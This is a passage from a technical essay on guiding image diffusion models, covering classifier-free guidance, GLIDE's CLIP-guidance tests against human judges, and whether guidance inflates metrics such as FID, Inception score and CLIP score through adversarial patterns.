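One classifier correction helps about as much as twelve more evaluations of the flow. Five help as much as twenty more while using half as many evaluations, and further corrections don't help. With the other flow model, five corrections (50 evaluations in total) gave an FID of 3.62, and the flow alone did slightly better with 52 evaluations (3.60). The classifier has half as many parameters as the flow, so each of its evaluations should take less compute. But Bojan and colleagues chose the size of each correction by searching for the best FID, which makes the corrected results look slightly better than they should.

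The last two rows of the table show results for a network that learns the score function of the photograph-derived states directly, without a classifier or adversarial training. It did slightly better than the robust classifier and worked equally well with both flow models, although it was never trained on the faulty states it was correcting. Bojan and colleagues used only this score model in their larger experiment, on 64 × 64 ImageNet images.

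## Classifier-free guidance as an answer to the adversarial suspicion

Adversarial training keeps the classifier and aims to improve its gradient. Ho and Salimans (2022) instead removed the classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, partly because classifier guidance complicates training by adding a second network that has to learn from noisy images.

FID and Inception score both depend on a classifier, and classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient at every step, as an adversarial attack would. "Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" therefore also raises the possibility that guidance improves these metrics "simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers". A related concern was that guided diffusion might score well because it had begun to resemble a GAN. GANs already did well on both metrics, and a GAN's generator learns from the gradient of its discriminator,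 which is also a classifier.

This suspicion was more prominent in the short version that Ho and Salimans presented at a 2021 workshop, where the introduction covers only the questions about attacks and GANs, and the practical drawbacks come later. The 2022 version puts the practical drawbacks first. Most people who adopted the method probably did so because it is simple, with one changed line of code in training and one in sampling.

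### One network, with and without labels

Classifier-free guidance needs a diffusion model that works both with a label and without one. A single network can learn both:

1. The training program takes a photograph and its label.
2. With a fixed probability, such as 10 or 20 per cent, it replaces the label with a special value that means "no label".
3. It adds noise to the photograph at a randomly chosen level.
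4. It trains the network to predict that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the label or its replacement.

Predicting the noise amounts to learning the score function. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the prediction $\epsilon(x_t, y)$ approximates $-\sigma_t \nabla \log p(x_t \mid y)$, and the prediction without a label, $\epsilon(x_t)$, approximates $-\sigma_t \nabla \log p(x_t)$.

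At each sampling step, the program runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the wanted label and once without, and combines the results:

$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t, y) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

It then takes an ordinary sampling step with $\tilde\epsilon$ in place of the network's own prediction. The guidance scale $w$ controls how much the label's effect on the prediction is exaggerated, and $w = 0$ gives plain conditional sampling. Many later papers define the scale as $1 + w$, so that 1 means no guidance.

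In Ho and Salimans's tests, dropping 10 or 20 per cent of the labels worked about equally well, and dropping half was consistently worse. Apparently only a small part of the network's capacity has to go to images without labels. The main drawback is slower sampling, because every step needs two passes through the diffusion network. A classifier is usually smaller than that network, so classifier guidance may be faster.

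### The implicit classifier

No part of this system outputs class probabilities, but Bayes' rule gives a classifier in terms of the two distributions that the network has learned:

$$p^i(y \mid x_t) \propto \frac{p(x_t \mid y)}{p(x_t)}$$

Ho and Salimans call this the implicit classifier. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

$$\nabla \log p^i(y \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$$

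Classifier guidance would add $w$ times this gradient to the conditional score function. The sum is

$$(1+w)\,\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) - w\,\nabla \log p(x_t)$$

which is the sampling rule again, apart from the factor $-\sigma_t$.

For example, suppose an image is a single number $x$ and there are two equally common classes, both bell curves with variance 1, centred on +2 and −2. If we want the class at +2, the conditional score function is $2 - x$, which is 2 at $x = 0$. The unconditional score function is 0 there because the contributions of the two classes cancel. The implicit classifier's gradient is therefore $2 - 0 = 2$, and with $w = 3$ the guided direction is $4 \times 2 - 3 \times 0 = 8$.

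The best possible classifier for these data, called the Bayes classifier, gives the wanted class a probability of $p = 1/(1 + e^{-4x})$. The gradient of its logarithm is $4(1 - p)$, which at $x = 0$ is also 2. The two gradients agree everywhere else too, so with exact score functions, classifier-free guidance is the same as guidance by the Bayes classifier. Both gradients fall to 0.07 at $x = 1$ and 0.001 at $x = 2$, so guidance acts mainly where the class is in doubt.

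As with other classifier guidance, the finished images don't in general follow a simple sharpened distribution, which multiplies each clean image's probability by a power of $p(y \mid x)$. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) explains why. The Bayes classifier's probability for a noisy image is the average of its probabilities for the clean images that the noisy image could become. Guidance raises that average to a power, whereas sharpening would average the powers. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a clean image with probability 0.9 or one with probability 0.1, and the power is 3. The average cubed is $0.5^3 = 0.125$, but the average of the cubes is 0.365. Guidance therefore gives less weight than sharpening would to a noisy image whose class is still uncertain, even if it might become a clear example of the class.

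### Better metrics without a classifier's gradient

Ho and Salimans tested their method on ImageNet with the same architectures as Dhariwal and Nichol. These results are for images of 128 × 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps and 50,000 images per row:

| Guidance scale $w$ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

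A little guidance improved both the Inception score and FID. Beyond $w = 0.3$, the Inception score kept rising while FID got worse, and at $w = 4$ FID was three times as high as without guidance. The images also became less varied.

With about the same number of steps, classifier-free guidance had a better FID than the 2.97 of ADM-G, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model, but each of its steps runs the diffusion network twice. With 128 steps, which makes the sampling compute roughly equal, its FID was 3.04 at $w = 0.3$ and 3.02 at $w = 0.4$ (the best value), practically tied with ADM-G.

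Other models have gained as much or more from classifier-free guidance. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that guidance at $w = 0.5$ lowered the FID of DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based diffusion model, from 9.62 to 2.27 on ImageNet images of 256 × 256 pixels.

Ho and Salimans asked whether a sampler can trade variety for better scores without computing a classifier's gradient, and their results show that it can. But the results don't show why *classifier* guidance had improved the metrics. Two methods can reach the same FID for different reasons, and some of ADM-G's gain could still have come from faint patterns. Testing this would require checking images from both methods with a held-out classifier unrelated to Inception, or asking people to name the class, and Ho and Salimans did neither.

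The missing corgis are some evidence against the suspicion, because the Inception score fell at the guidance scale where they were missing. But misleading patterns could still transfer to Inception better when guidance is stronger.

*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) still warns that emphasising a classifier's most confident predictions may produce adversarial artifacts. The evidence is slight, because giving those predictions less weight improved FID only from 5.34 to 5.28.

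### Scoring higher than photographs

The results also don't show that the metrics are trustworthy. Santurkar and colleagues measured an Inception score of 331.9 for real ImageNet photographs, possibly at a different image size, which affects the score. Ho and Salimans's generated images scored 421 at $w = 4$. Generated images can't be more realistic than photographs, so the Inception score was no longer measuring realism at that setting.

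This doesn't mean the images fooled Inception. Many photographs are cluttered or ambiguous, so a set of very typical dogs and teapots is easier to label. Li and Jiao (2025) prove something close to this in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution*. With exact score functions, guidance lowers the average of $1/p(y \mid x)$, where $p$ is the Bayes classifier's probability for the wanted class. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

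The average reciprocal mostly reflects the worst images, since a probability of 0.01 counts as 100 and one of 0.99 as about 1. In the one-dimensional example, unguided samples average exactly 2, although the value at the centre of the class is only 1.0003. About 98 per cent of the excess over 1 comes from the 2 per cent of samples that fall below zero, on the other class's side. The proof therefore shows that guidance removes samples that resemble another class, but it implies little about typical samples.

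Li and Jiao checked this with a pretrained diffusion model, generating 20 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and scoring them with Inception. The average score improved as the guidance scale rose, as predicted, but at every scale below 10 some images scored worse than their unguided counterparts.

Even an exact implicit classifier could strengthen patterns that people can't see. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, such patterns are real evidence of the class, and the Bayes classifier uses all the evidence. Suppose a faint pattern occurs in 60 per cent of cat pictures and 40 per cent of dog pictures, the two classes are equally common, and nothing else in the picture reveals the class. In a distribution sharpened with $w = 3$, the odds that a cat picture contains the pattern rise from 1.5 to $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$, so the share of cat pictures with the pattern rises from 60 to 84 per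 cent. Another classifier that had learned the pattern would become more confident, but viewers wouldn't notice a difference. The effect should be much weaker in practice, because guidance fades once the visible content makes the class clear, but Ho and Salimans didn't test for it.

### Must an attack follow a gradient?

Ho and Salimans also give a mathematical reason why their method can't be a gradient-based attack. The gradient of a single-valued function, such as a log-probability, is a conservative field, which means that the changes along any closed path add up to zero. A diffusion network outputs its prediction directly, and nothing forces these outputs to be conservative. The difference between two predictions is therefore not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans conclude that the sampler's steps "do not resemble classifier gradients at all."

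The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a field that isn't a gradient can still be very close to one. Suppose a classifier's gradient in two dimensions has length 1 everywhere, and we add a slight rotation, $0.01\,(-x_2, x_1)$. The line integral of the new field around a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin is about 0.06. It would be zero for a gradient, so no classifier has this field as its gradient. Everywhere inside the circle, the new field points within 0.6 degrees of the original classifier's gradient.

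With exact score functions, the guidance direction is a classifier's gradient, so the argument also has the odd implication that guidance would be an adversarial attack with a perfectly trained network but not with a slightly worse one.

A small step $v$ changes a classifier's log-probability by about $v^\top \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$, so any step for which this product is positive raises the classifier's score, even if $v$ is not a gradient of anything. Attacks that transfer between networks, for example, follow one network's gradient and raise another's score. The 2021 version of "Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" concluded that the sampling procedure "is not adversarial against image classifiers". The 2022 version adds "using classifier gradients", which makes the claim narrower and true by construction, because the procedure uses no classifier gradients.

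Zhao and Schwing (2025) found in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* that classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance behave rather alike in practice. They trained diffusion models on one-dimensional points in two classes, centred on +1 and −1, and plotted each sample's path from noise to data. With both methods, a larger guidance scale bent the paths away from the decision boundary, where the classes are hardest to tell apart. The same is true of the example with classes at +2 and −2.

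Zhao and Schwing then kept the diffusion model and starting noise fixed but replaced a nonlinear classifier with a linear one. At guidance scale 1, a sizeable share of the samples ended up in the wrong class. They conclude that a misleading classifier can make the samples arbitrarily bad, and they report something similar for classifier-free guidance.

This suggests that we should think of classifier-free guidance as guidance by one particular classifier, which is as good or bad as the diffusion model behind it. The evidence comes from toy data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and none of the experiments looked for faint patterns. Part of the theory also seems mistaken. Zhao and Schwing doubt the assumption, used to derive classifier guidance, that the added noise doesn't depend on the label. But this holds by design, since the forward process adds noise in the same way for every class. The discrepancies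 they measured more likely come from imperfect networks and a finite number of steps.

### Why a generative model may be a better guide

Both methods use a classifier, but the one in classifier-free guidance is implicit in a generative model. In *Guidance*, Dieleman argues that this makes it less prone to adversarial directions, because an ordinary classifier can take shortcuts and ignore most of the image, while a generative model has to account for all of it.

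In the earlier example, where horses mostly stand on grass, a classifier can rely on the grass. But a diffusion model that ignored the horse would predict the noise badly wherever the horse is, and training would correct it. The implicit classifier would still treat grass as evidence of a horse, because grass is more common in pictures of horses than in other pictures, but its gradient should also point towards a horse.

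Dieleman also notes that the standard training loss gives relatively little weight to low noise levels, where fine detail matters most, so diffusion models spend less of their capacity on details that people can't see. He uses this to explain why diffusion models suit images in general. By the same reasoning, an implicit classifier built from such a model should be less sensitive to faint patterns than a classifier that training rewards for using them.

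Ho and Salimans were less sure that the implicit classifier would work. They cite earlier findings that classifiers derived from generative models are generally less accurate than classifiers trained directly, and can be unreliable when the model doesn't fit the data. Their experiments suggest that these weaknesses matter little for guidance. Dieleman's explanation is a plausible intuition, but he doesn't test it. A good test would be to push photographs towards another class with the implicit classifier alone, as Kawar and colleagues did with their robust classifier, and see whether recognisable features appear.

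The implicit classifier has a weakness of its own, because it is the difference between two imperfect predictions. If the conditional prediction has an error $e_c$ and the unconditional one an error $e_u$, the guided prediction has an error of

$$(1+w)\,e_c - w\,e_u$$

At $w = 3$, an error of 0.1 in the conditional prediction and −0.1 in the unconditional prediction become an error of 0.7 in the guided prediction. If both errors are 0.1, the result is still 0.1. Using one network for both predictions therefore probably helps, because it is likely to make similar mistakes in each.

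*What does guidance do?* (2024) studies this problem for pairs of classes in one dimension. According to the summary in *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), samples gather at the edges of the wanted class as the scale rises. At a large enough scale, even a small error in the score function can carry them far outside the data. The 2024 paper's ImageNet test used classifier guidance because Ho and Salimans had released no models. Pictures of tigers looked best at a scale of 5, the largest that caused no such error, and developed oddities above it.

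### Saturated colours

Ho and Salimans noticed that their images had saturated colours at $w = 3$. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) lists this, along with reduced variety, as a common drawback of strong guidance.

The Bayes classifier doesn't explain mode collapse well, since its gradient almost vanishes at the centre of the class. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, point instead to the unconditional model. Images generated without a label look much worse than those generated with one, so the unconditional model must be a coarse approximation. The paper represents the unconditional model as a single bell curve and the conditional model as a mixture of several.

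The one-dimensional example shows what a coarse unconditional model can do. Replace the exact unconditional distribution with a single bell curve that has the same mean, 0, and the same variance, 5. Its score function is $-x/5$. At $w = 3$, the guided direction becomes

$$4(2 - x) + \frac{3x}{5} = 8 - 3.4x$$

which is zero at $x \approx 2.35$ instead of 2. Guidance now pulls samples past the centre of their own class. It also packs them together, because this direction is the score function of a bell curve with a variance of 0.29, compared with 1 for the real class. If $x$ measured the strength of a colour, the pictures would come out both too colourful and too similar.

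Pfrommer and colleagues derive the guided distribution exactly for their model. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the unconditional mean by $1 + w$. It also draws samples towards the one image the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero. This second effect has a limit, so some variety should survive at any guidance scale.

They tested the prediction on a large text-to-image model with prompts whose images split about evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As the scale rose, the version that appeared in an approximation of the zero-noise image became more common, but the other didn't disappear.

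If this account is right, some of the benefit of guidance has little to do with recognising a class. The unconditional prediction acts like a worse model's prediction, and moving away from it corrects faults that both predictions share. Karras and co-workers use this in autoguidance, which replaces the unconditional prediction with a weaker model's. When both models receive the same label, the difference between their predictions contains little evidence about the class. This is another way guidance could improve metrics without an adversarial effect, but it applies to classifier-free guidance and can't rule out such an effect in ADM-G.

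### Misleading a scorer without its gradient

Oversaturation can raise an image's scores even when no scorer guides the sampling. *Guidance Matters* (2026) examines images from Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, at guidance scales from 5.5 to 20 (the scale here is $1 + w$). As the scale rose, so did the ratings from CLIP and from HPS v2 and ImageReward, two networks trained to predict which images people prefer, but the colours also became too strong and artifacts appeared. A scorer that rates only an image's appearance, without the prompt, tended to give lower ratings at large scales.

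Part of the improvement was real, because stronger guidance makes pictures fit their prompts better. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers and colours, the overall score was 55.8 per cent at a guidance scale of 5.5 and 56.1 to 59.6 per cent at eight larger scales.

A method can score better simply because it uses stronger guidance, which makes methods hard to compare. To demonstrate this, *Guidance Matters* introduces a deliberately unhelpful technique that blanks out random words of the prompt to get an additional, weaker prediction. Most of the technique's apparent advantage came from stronger guidance. By HPS v2's ratings, it beat ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 on 62 per cent of prompts in one test set, but on only 48 per cent when ordinary guidance used a matching scale of about 8.

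An oversaturated image of an astronaut on a horse is not adversarial in the sense used here, because people still see the astronaut and the horse. But its score overstates its quality, even though it was generated without the scorer's gradient. Avoiding classifier gradients therefore removes only one way of misleading a metric.

In *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026) bring back a scorer's gradient, but only to train a small network that chooses $w$ at each step. According to them, most text-to-image systems use a constant $w$ of about 7.5, which raises CLIP scores but can cause artifacts and oversaturation. Their network learns from a reward, such as the CLIP score, and from a discriminator that tries to tell guided images from real ones at the same noise level, hence "adversarial" in the title. They report better results than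 with constant guidance on text-to-image benchmarks.

In principle, the small network could learn to exploit CLIP. But it controls only one number per step, so it can only change how far the image moves along the difference between the two predictions, not add a pattern. It is more likely to pick a scale whose images get too high a CLIP score, which the discriminator and a penalty on large values of $w$ both discourage.

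## GLIDE's test of CLIP guidance against human judges

Ho and Salimans suspected that a classifier's gradient could inflate quality metrics, but they didn't ask people to judge the pictures. In late 2021, researchers at OpenAI asked people to judge pictures made with CLIP guidance. This is the same procedure as classifier guidance, with CLIP's image-text similarity in place of the classifier's log-probability. People who made art online were already guiding diffusion models this way.

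### Programs that used the public CLIP models

In 2021, Crowson wrote programs that pair OpenAI's public CLIP models with a diffusion model. EleutherAI's *CLIP-Guided Diffusion* describes this as a way to make images from text that needs few resources, because both networks already exist. The diffusion model was usually one of Dhariwal and Nichol's, trained on ImageNet without captions, so CLIP's gradient had to supply all the information about the prompt.

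The public CLIP models trained on ordinary pictures, but most of a sampler's intermediate images are noisy. Disco Diffusion, a program that can use a small denoising network Crowson trained, gives CLIP a mixture of the noisy image $x_t$ and the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$, the diffusion model's one-step guess of the final picture. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider* computes it as

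$$x_{\text{in}} = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat x_0 + \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right) x_t$$

At the start of sampling, the square root is close to 1, so CLIP's input is almost entirely the estimate, which is blurry but not noisy. By the end, the input is mostly $x_t$, which has little noise left.

The program then averages over cutouts, as VQGAN+CLIP did. By default it draws 16 views four times per step for each CLIP model. For the noisiest 400 of the 1,000 stages, 12 of the 16 views show the whole picture and four are crops. After that, four show the whole picture and 12 are crops, presumably because the layout forms first and the details later. The program also penalises pixel values outside the valid colour range and limits the size of each push. An optional penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels makes the picture smoother.

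The smoothness penalty is on by default in afiaka87's *clip-guided-diffusion*, a packaged version of Crowson's program. The package's maintainer, Clay Mullis, warns that generation can be somewhat unstable and that users may have to adjust the weights of the CLIP, smoothness and colour-range terms for some captions.

Whatever the programmers had in mind, the smoothness penalty should work against adversarial images, as the averaging does, because it makes fine patterns costly.

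### A CLIP model trained on noise

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, thought these programs needed so many additions largely because the public CLIP models had never trained on noisy or blurry images. They therefore trained a noised CLIP, just as Dhariwal and Nichol had trained a noise-aware classifier. Its image encoder $f$ receives the noisy image and the stage $t$, and it otherwise learns in the same way as the original. Guidance then moves the mean of each sampling step by

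$$s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\left(f(x_t, t) \cdot g(c)\right)$$

where $g(c)$ is the embedding of the caption $c$ and a guidance scale of $s = 0$ means no guidance.

The dot product isn't a log-probability, but in an ideal CLIP its gradient would still be the right one, up to a constant factor. CLIP's training loss is lowest when the dot product, multiplied by a scale that CLIP learns, equals

$$\log \frac{p(x_t, c)}{p(x_t)\,p(c)} + \text{const}$$

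The gradient of this with respect to the image is $\nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$, which is also the gradient of the implicit classifier in classifier-free guidance. With exact networks, the two methods would push an image in the same direction. If their pictures differ at comparable guidance strengths, errors in the networks must be the cause.

Nichol and colleagues compared noised CLIP with Crowson's program in an appendix. They trained a small noised CLIP on the same data as the public CLIP models and used it, at a fixed guidance scale of 15, to guide an ImageNet diffusion model at 64 × 64 pixels. That model took a class label as input, so they gave it a new random one at every step. A diffusion upsampler then enlarged the pictures to 256 × 256. Crowson's program guided a 256 × 256 model directly, using a public CLIP model, augmentations and extra losses. Nichol and colleagues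 judged the noised CLIP's pictures to be of equal or higher quality, although their method used no augmentations or extra losses.

This is weak evidence about noise, because the judgment rests on sample pictures and the two set-ups differ in more than the CLIP model. GLIDE applied CLIP guidance to a 64 × 64 image, and an upsampler then added the fine detail without CLIP's gradient. Crowson's program guided a larger image and had no such upsampler. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, about a twelfth as many as a 224 × 224 image. By the linear argument, tiny coordinated changes can therefore raise the score only about a twelfth as much, if the average weight is the same. The upsampler may also have smoothed away faint patterns.

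Noise can't be the only reason for the augmentations. In the BigGAN and VQGAN searches, CLIP received pictures with no diffusion noise, and averaging over augmented copies still seemed to help. A more informative test would compare a public CLIP with a CLIP trained on noised images, at the same resolution, each with and without augmentations.

A safety test in the same paper gives some evidence that CLIP's gradient carries real content. Nichol and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a dataset filtered to remove images of people. On its own, the model produced no recognisable people in their tests. When they used it in Crowson's program with a public CLIP model and the prompt "a happy person", the combination had some ability to draw face-like objects. The diffusion model had seen few if any faces in training, so the faces probably came from CLIP's gradient.

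### Two kinds of guidance on one model

The main experiment used a 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model, which makes 64 × 64 images from captions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter upsampler. Nichol and colleagues first trained the diffusion model with captions, then trained it further with 20 per cent of the captions left blank so that it could use classifier-free guidance. For CLIP guidance, they trained a larger noised CLIP on an equal mixture of the original CLIP's data and the data for DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier text-to-image model.

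The diffusion model received the caption as input in every condition, including the one without guidance. CLIP therefore only had to strengthen the caption's effect, whereas in Crowson's programs all of that effect had to come from CLIP.

The GLIDE researchers generated images at a range of guidance scales for 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, the dataset of captioned photographs that Liu and colleagues had also used. They plotted FID against Inception score, and precision against recall. In both plots classifier-free guidance was nearly always better, in that for almost any setting of CLIP guidance, some setting of classifier-free guidance did at least as well on both metrics.

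The result reversed in the plot of CLIP score against FID, where CLIP guidance reached a much higher CLIP score for a given FID. A separate network, the public CLIP model ViT-B/16, computed this score as 100 times the cosine between the image and caption embeddings.

Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance got this result by "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" rather than by making pictures that fitted their captions better. They tested this by asking people.

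### The human comparison

Judges saw two 256 × 256 pixel images at a time and chose either the more photorealistic one or the one that better matched a caption, depending on the question. They could also say that neither was significantly better, which counted as half a win for each. Nichol and colleagues first used these comparisons to find the guidance scale people preferred for each method, which was 2 for CLIP guidance and 3 for classifier-free guidance. (A classifier-free scale of 1 means no guidance here, so 3 corresponds to $w = 2$ in Ho and Salimans's convention.) They then compared the two methods at those scales with each other and with unguided sampling, collecting 1,000 comparisons for each question.

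They report the results as Elo scores, a system best known from chess. Only differences between scores matter. If methods A and B have scores $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected share of wins for A is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\sigma_A - \sigma_B)/400}}$$

(The formula printed in *GLIDE* has the opposite sign, which looks like a misprint, since it would give the preferred method the lower score.)

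| Question | No guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | −88.6 | −73.2 | 82.7 |
| Caption match | −106.2 | 29.3 | 110.9 |

For photorealism, classifier-free guidance is $82.7 + 73.2 = 155.9$ points ahead of CLIP guidance, which corresponds to winning 71 per cent of comparisons. The other differences convert in the same way:

| Comparison | Wins on photorealism (%) | Wins on caption match (%) |
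|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance against CLIP guidance | 71 | 62 |
| Classifier-free guidance against none | 73 | 78 |
| CLIP guidance against none | 52 | 69 |

The margin of error on these percentages is about 3 points if each pair of methods had 1,000 comparisons per question, or about 5 points if the three pairs shared the 1,000. In both cases classifier-free guidance is clearly ahead of CLIP guidance, and 52 per cent is within the margin of error of an even split. Counting ties as half wins pulls every figure towards 50, so the split must have been wider among people who saw a difference.

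People therefore disagreed with the CLIP score about which method matched captions better. But they preferred CLIP guidance to no guidance on caption match 69 per cent of the time. This figure should have been close to 50 if CLIP guidance had only added patterns that nobody can see, so part of the gain in CLIP score came from images that people could see matched their captions better.

CLIP guidance hardly improved realism at all. This may have little to do with adversarial images, because another experiment in the same paper, a comparison with DALL-E, shows much the same pattern without any gradient. DALL-E can generate many candidates for a caption and let CLIP pick the best, which is called reranking. Nichol and colleagues compared their model with DALL-E at two settings of its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are:

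| DALL-E setting | GLIDE's wins on photorealism (%) | GLIDE's wins on caption match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, no reranking | 91 | 83 |
| Temperature 1.0, reranked | 89 | 71 |
| Temperature 0.85, no reranking | 84 | 80 |
| Temperature 0.85, reranked | 87 | 69 |

Reranking raised DALL-E's Elo score for caption match by about 120 points at the higher temperature and 102 at the lower one. CLIP guidance raised the caption-match score by about 136 points. Reranking had no consistent effect on realism, raising that score by 39 points at one temperature and lowering it by 42 at the other.

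The generators are different, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. But reranking didn't improve realism either, even though choosing among finished pictures gives much less opportunity to exploit a scorer than following its gradient over hundreds of steps. This suggests that CLIP's similarity score contains little information about realism.

### How separate was the scoring model?

The scores came from a different CLIP model than the one used for guidance, so a quirk found only in the guiding network's weights cannot explain why they were high. The gain must have come from real content or from features that raise both networks' scores.

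The guiding and scoring models probably shared many non-robust features, because they were similar in training and design. Both learned by matching images to captions, and half of the data in the guiding model's main training run came from the original CLIP's dataset. Both are vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches. The guiding model used a 16 × 16 grid and the scoring model a 14 × 14 grid, so each patch covered a similar share of the picture. The models differed mainly in size, input resolution and training on noise.

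Liu and colleagues checked Big Sleep's images with an older retrieval network, which was a more independent check because it was not a CLIP model. Nichol and colleagues instead used human judges, who are more independent still.

### What the human test doesn't settle

The human judges' choices show that CLIP score was a poor guide to which method was better, but they don't show which image features raised the score. Those features could have been faint patterns, as Nichol and colleagues suspected, or something else.

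CLIP's score may rise with visible features that people don't value, such as written words, repeated objects, or the typical look of pictures with such captions, and it may miss features that people do value. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) found that their system, DALL-E 2, was worse than GLIDE at giving objects the right colours for the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube". They suspect that CLIP's embedding does not record which colour belongs to which object. If so, CLIP guidance would do little to correct swapped colours, and a picture that fits the caption badly would still score well without any hidden pattern.

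Realism may also have influenced people's judgments of how well the pictures matched their captions. CLIP-guided pictures lost 71 per cent of the realism comparisons, and people may prefer a more realistic picture even when asked only about the caption.

CLIP often disagrees with people even when it only ranks finished pictures. In *Human Preference Score* (2023), one CLIP model picked people's preferred image 32.9 per cent of the time. A scorer that rates only an image's appearance, without the prompt, did so 31.4 per cent of the time. Such disagreement is therefore too common to be strong evidence that an image is adversarial.

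The CLIP scores and the human judgments also came from slightly different images. The scores came from 64 × 64 images over a range of guidance scales, while people saw enlarged images at one scale per method. The high scores are misleading only if the CLIP-guided images that people saw scored at least as well as the others. The curves make this plausible, but they compare the methods at equal FID, and the scales that people preferred need not have equal FID. The upsampler could also have removed an adversarial pattern or damaged an image that contained one.

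Several simple tests would narrow this down. Researchers could score the same images again after random shifts and recolouring, and see whether the scores of the CLIP-guided ones fall more. They could also compare scores before and after enlarging the images, or score them with a network trained on other data. Another test would be to show people pairs of images with equal CLIP scores, one from each method. If people preferred the classifier-free image in most pairs, CLIP scores would be inflated for CLIP-guided images in particular. Researchers would still have to inspect the changes the gradient made to learn whether they were faint patterns or visible oddities.

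### What later text-to-image systems adopted

Most later systems chose classifier-free guidance, which doesn't require a CLIP model trained on noisy images. In another of Nichol and colleagues' human comparisons, a 300-million-parameter model with classifier-free guidance beat the 3.5-billion-parameter model without guidance about 57 per cent of the time on realism and 64 per cent on caption match. *HyperHuman* (2023) described guidance scales of about 7 to 8 as the common choice in practice.

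Crowson's own software also changed. In *v-diffusion-pytorch*, Crowson and Chainbreakers AI label classifier-free sampling "best", though only one of their models supports it. They keep CLIP guidance as an option for all the models.

DALL-E 2 used CLIP without following its gradient. One network turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, and a diffusion model draws a picture from that embedding, with classifier-free guidance in both stages. An embedding contains more information than its similarity to any one caption. Ramesh and colleagues took a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" on it, which CLIP labelled an iPod with 99.98 per cent probability. When they gave the photograph's embedding to their diffusion model, it still drew apples and never an iPod. A sampler that followed the similarity score for "iPod" would have had almost no room to improve that photograph's score.

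Other researchers continued to use CLIP's gradient. *Draw Your Art Dream* (2022) used a noised CLIP to guide the synthesis of paintings. In *UPainting* (2022), Li, Xu and colleagues objected that training a noised CLIP is expensive and prevents the use of the many existing CLIP models. They also argued that the noisiest images contain too little information to compare with a caption. Their system gives public CLIP models the same mixture of noisy image and clean-image estimate that Disco Diffusion uses. It averages the gradients of three models and omits CLIP guidance for the first 10 of 50 steps. It also uses classifier-free guidance.

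UPainting reached an FID of 8.34 on MS-COCO, compared with 12.24 for GLIDE and 14.24 for Stable Diffusion. These systems differ in their training data and architecture, so the figures don't isolate the effect of CLIP guidance. Li and colleagues chose the guidance settings using FID and a CLIP-based score. The CLIP-based score has the weakness that Nichol and colleagues had suspected, because models closely related to the scoring model guided the image generation.

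*End to End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, 2023) computes CLIP's gradient on a fully generated picture instead of a one-step estimate. The method improved results on a set of unusual prompts, and both metrics and human evaluations supported it. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still guides its edits with CLIP, which it applies to the clean-image estimate while augmenting both image and text.

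Evaluation changed more slowly. Ramesh and colleagues repeated the human comparisons but chose their sampling settings using a model that predicted human judgments from CLIP features. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) relied on human comparisons instead of FID and CLIP score, because those metrics measure aesthetics and composition poorly.

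## Guiding diffusion with classifiers trained only on clean images

Classifier-free guidance can only strengthen a condition that the diffusion model has already learned to take as input. To generate faces that match a sketch, or birds of a species the model has no label for, a user has to collect examples and retrain the model. Classifier guidance doesn't require retraining the diffusion model, but it needs a classifier trained on noisy images. Networks that outline faces, identify birds or compare pictures with text are easy to download, but most were trained only on clean images. Training-free guidance uses one of these networks, without further training, to steer a diffusion model.

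Sometimes researchers want to study the classifier guiding the diffusion model. To find out what a particular classifier classifies as a great white shark, they have to follow its gradient and can't substitute another classifier with better-behaved gradients.

### Scoring a guess at the final picture

The sampler has no clean image to score until the end, so the program gives the scorer the clean-image estimate instead. Noising turns a clean image $x_0$ into $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. If we put the diffusion network's predicted noise $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ in place of the true noise and solve for the clean image, we get

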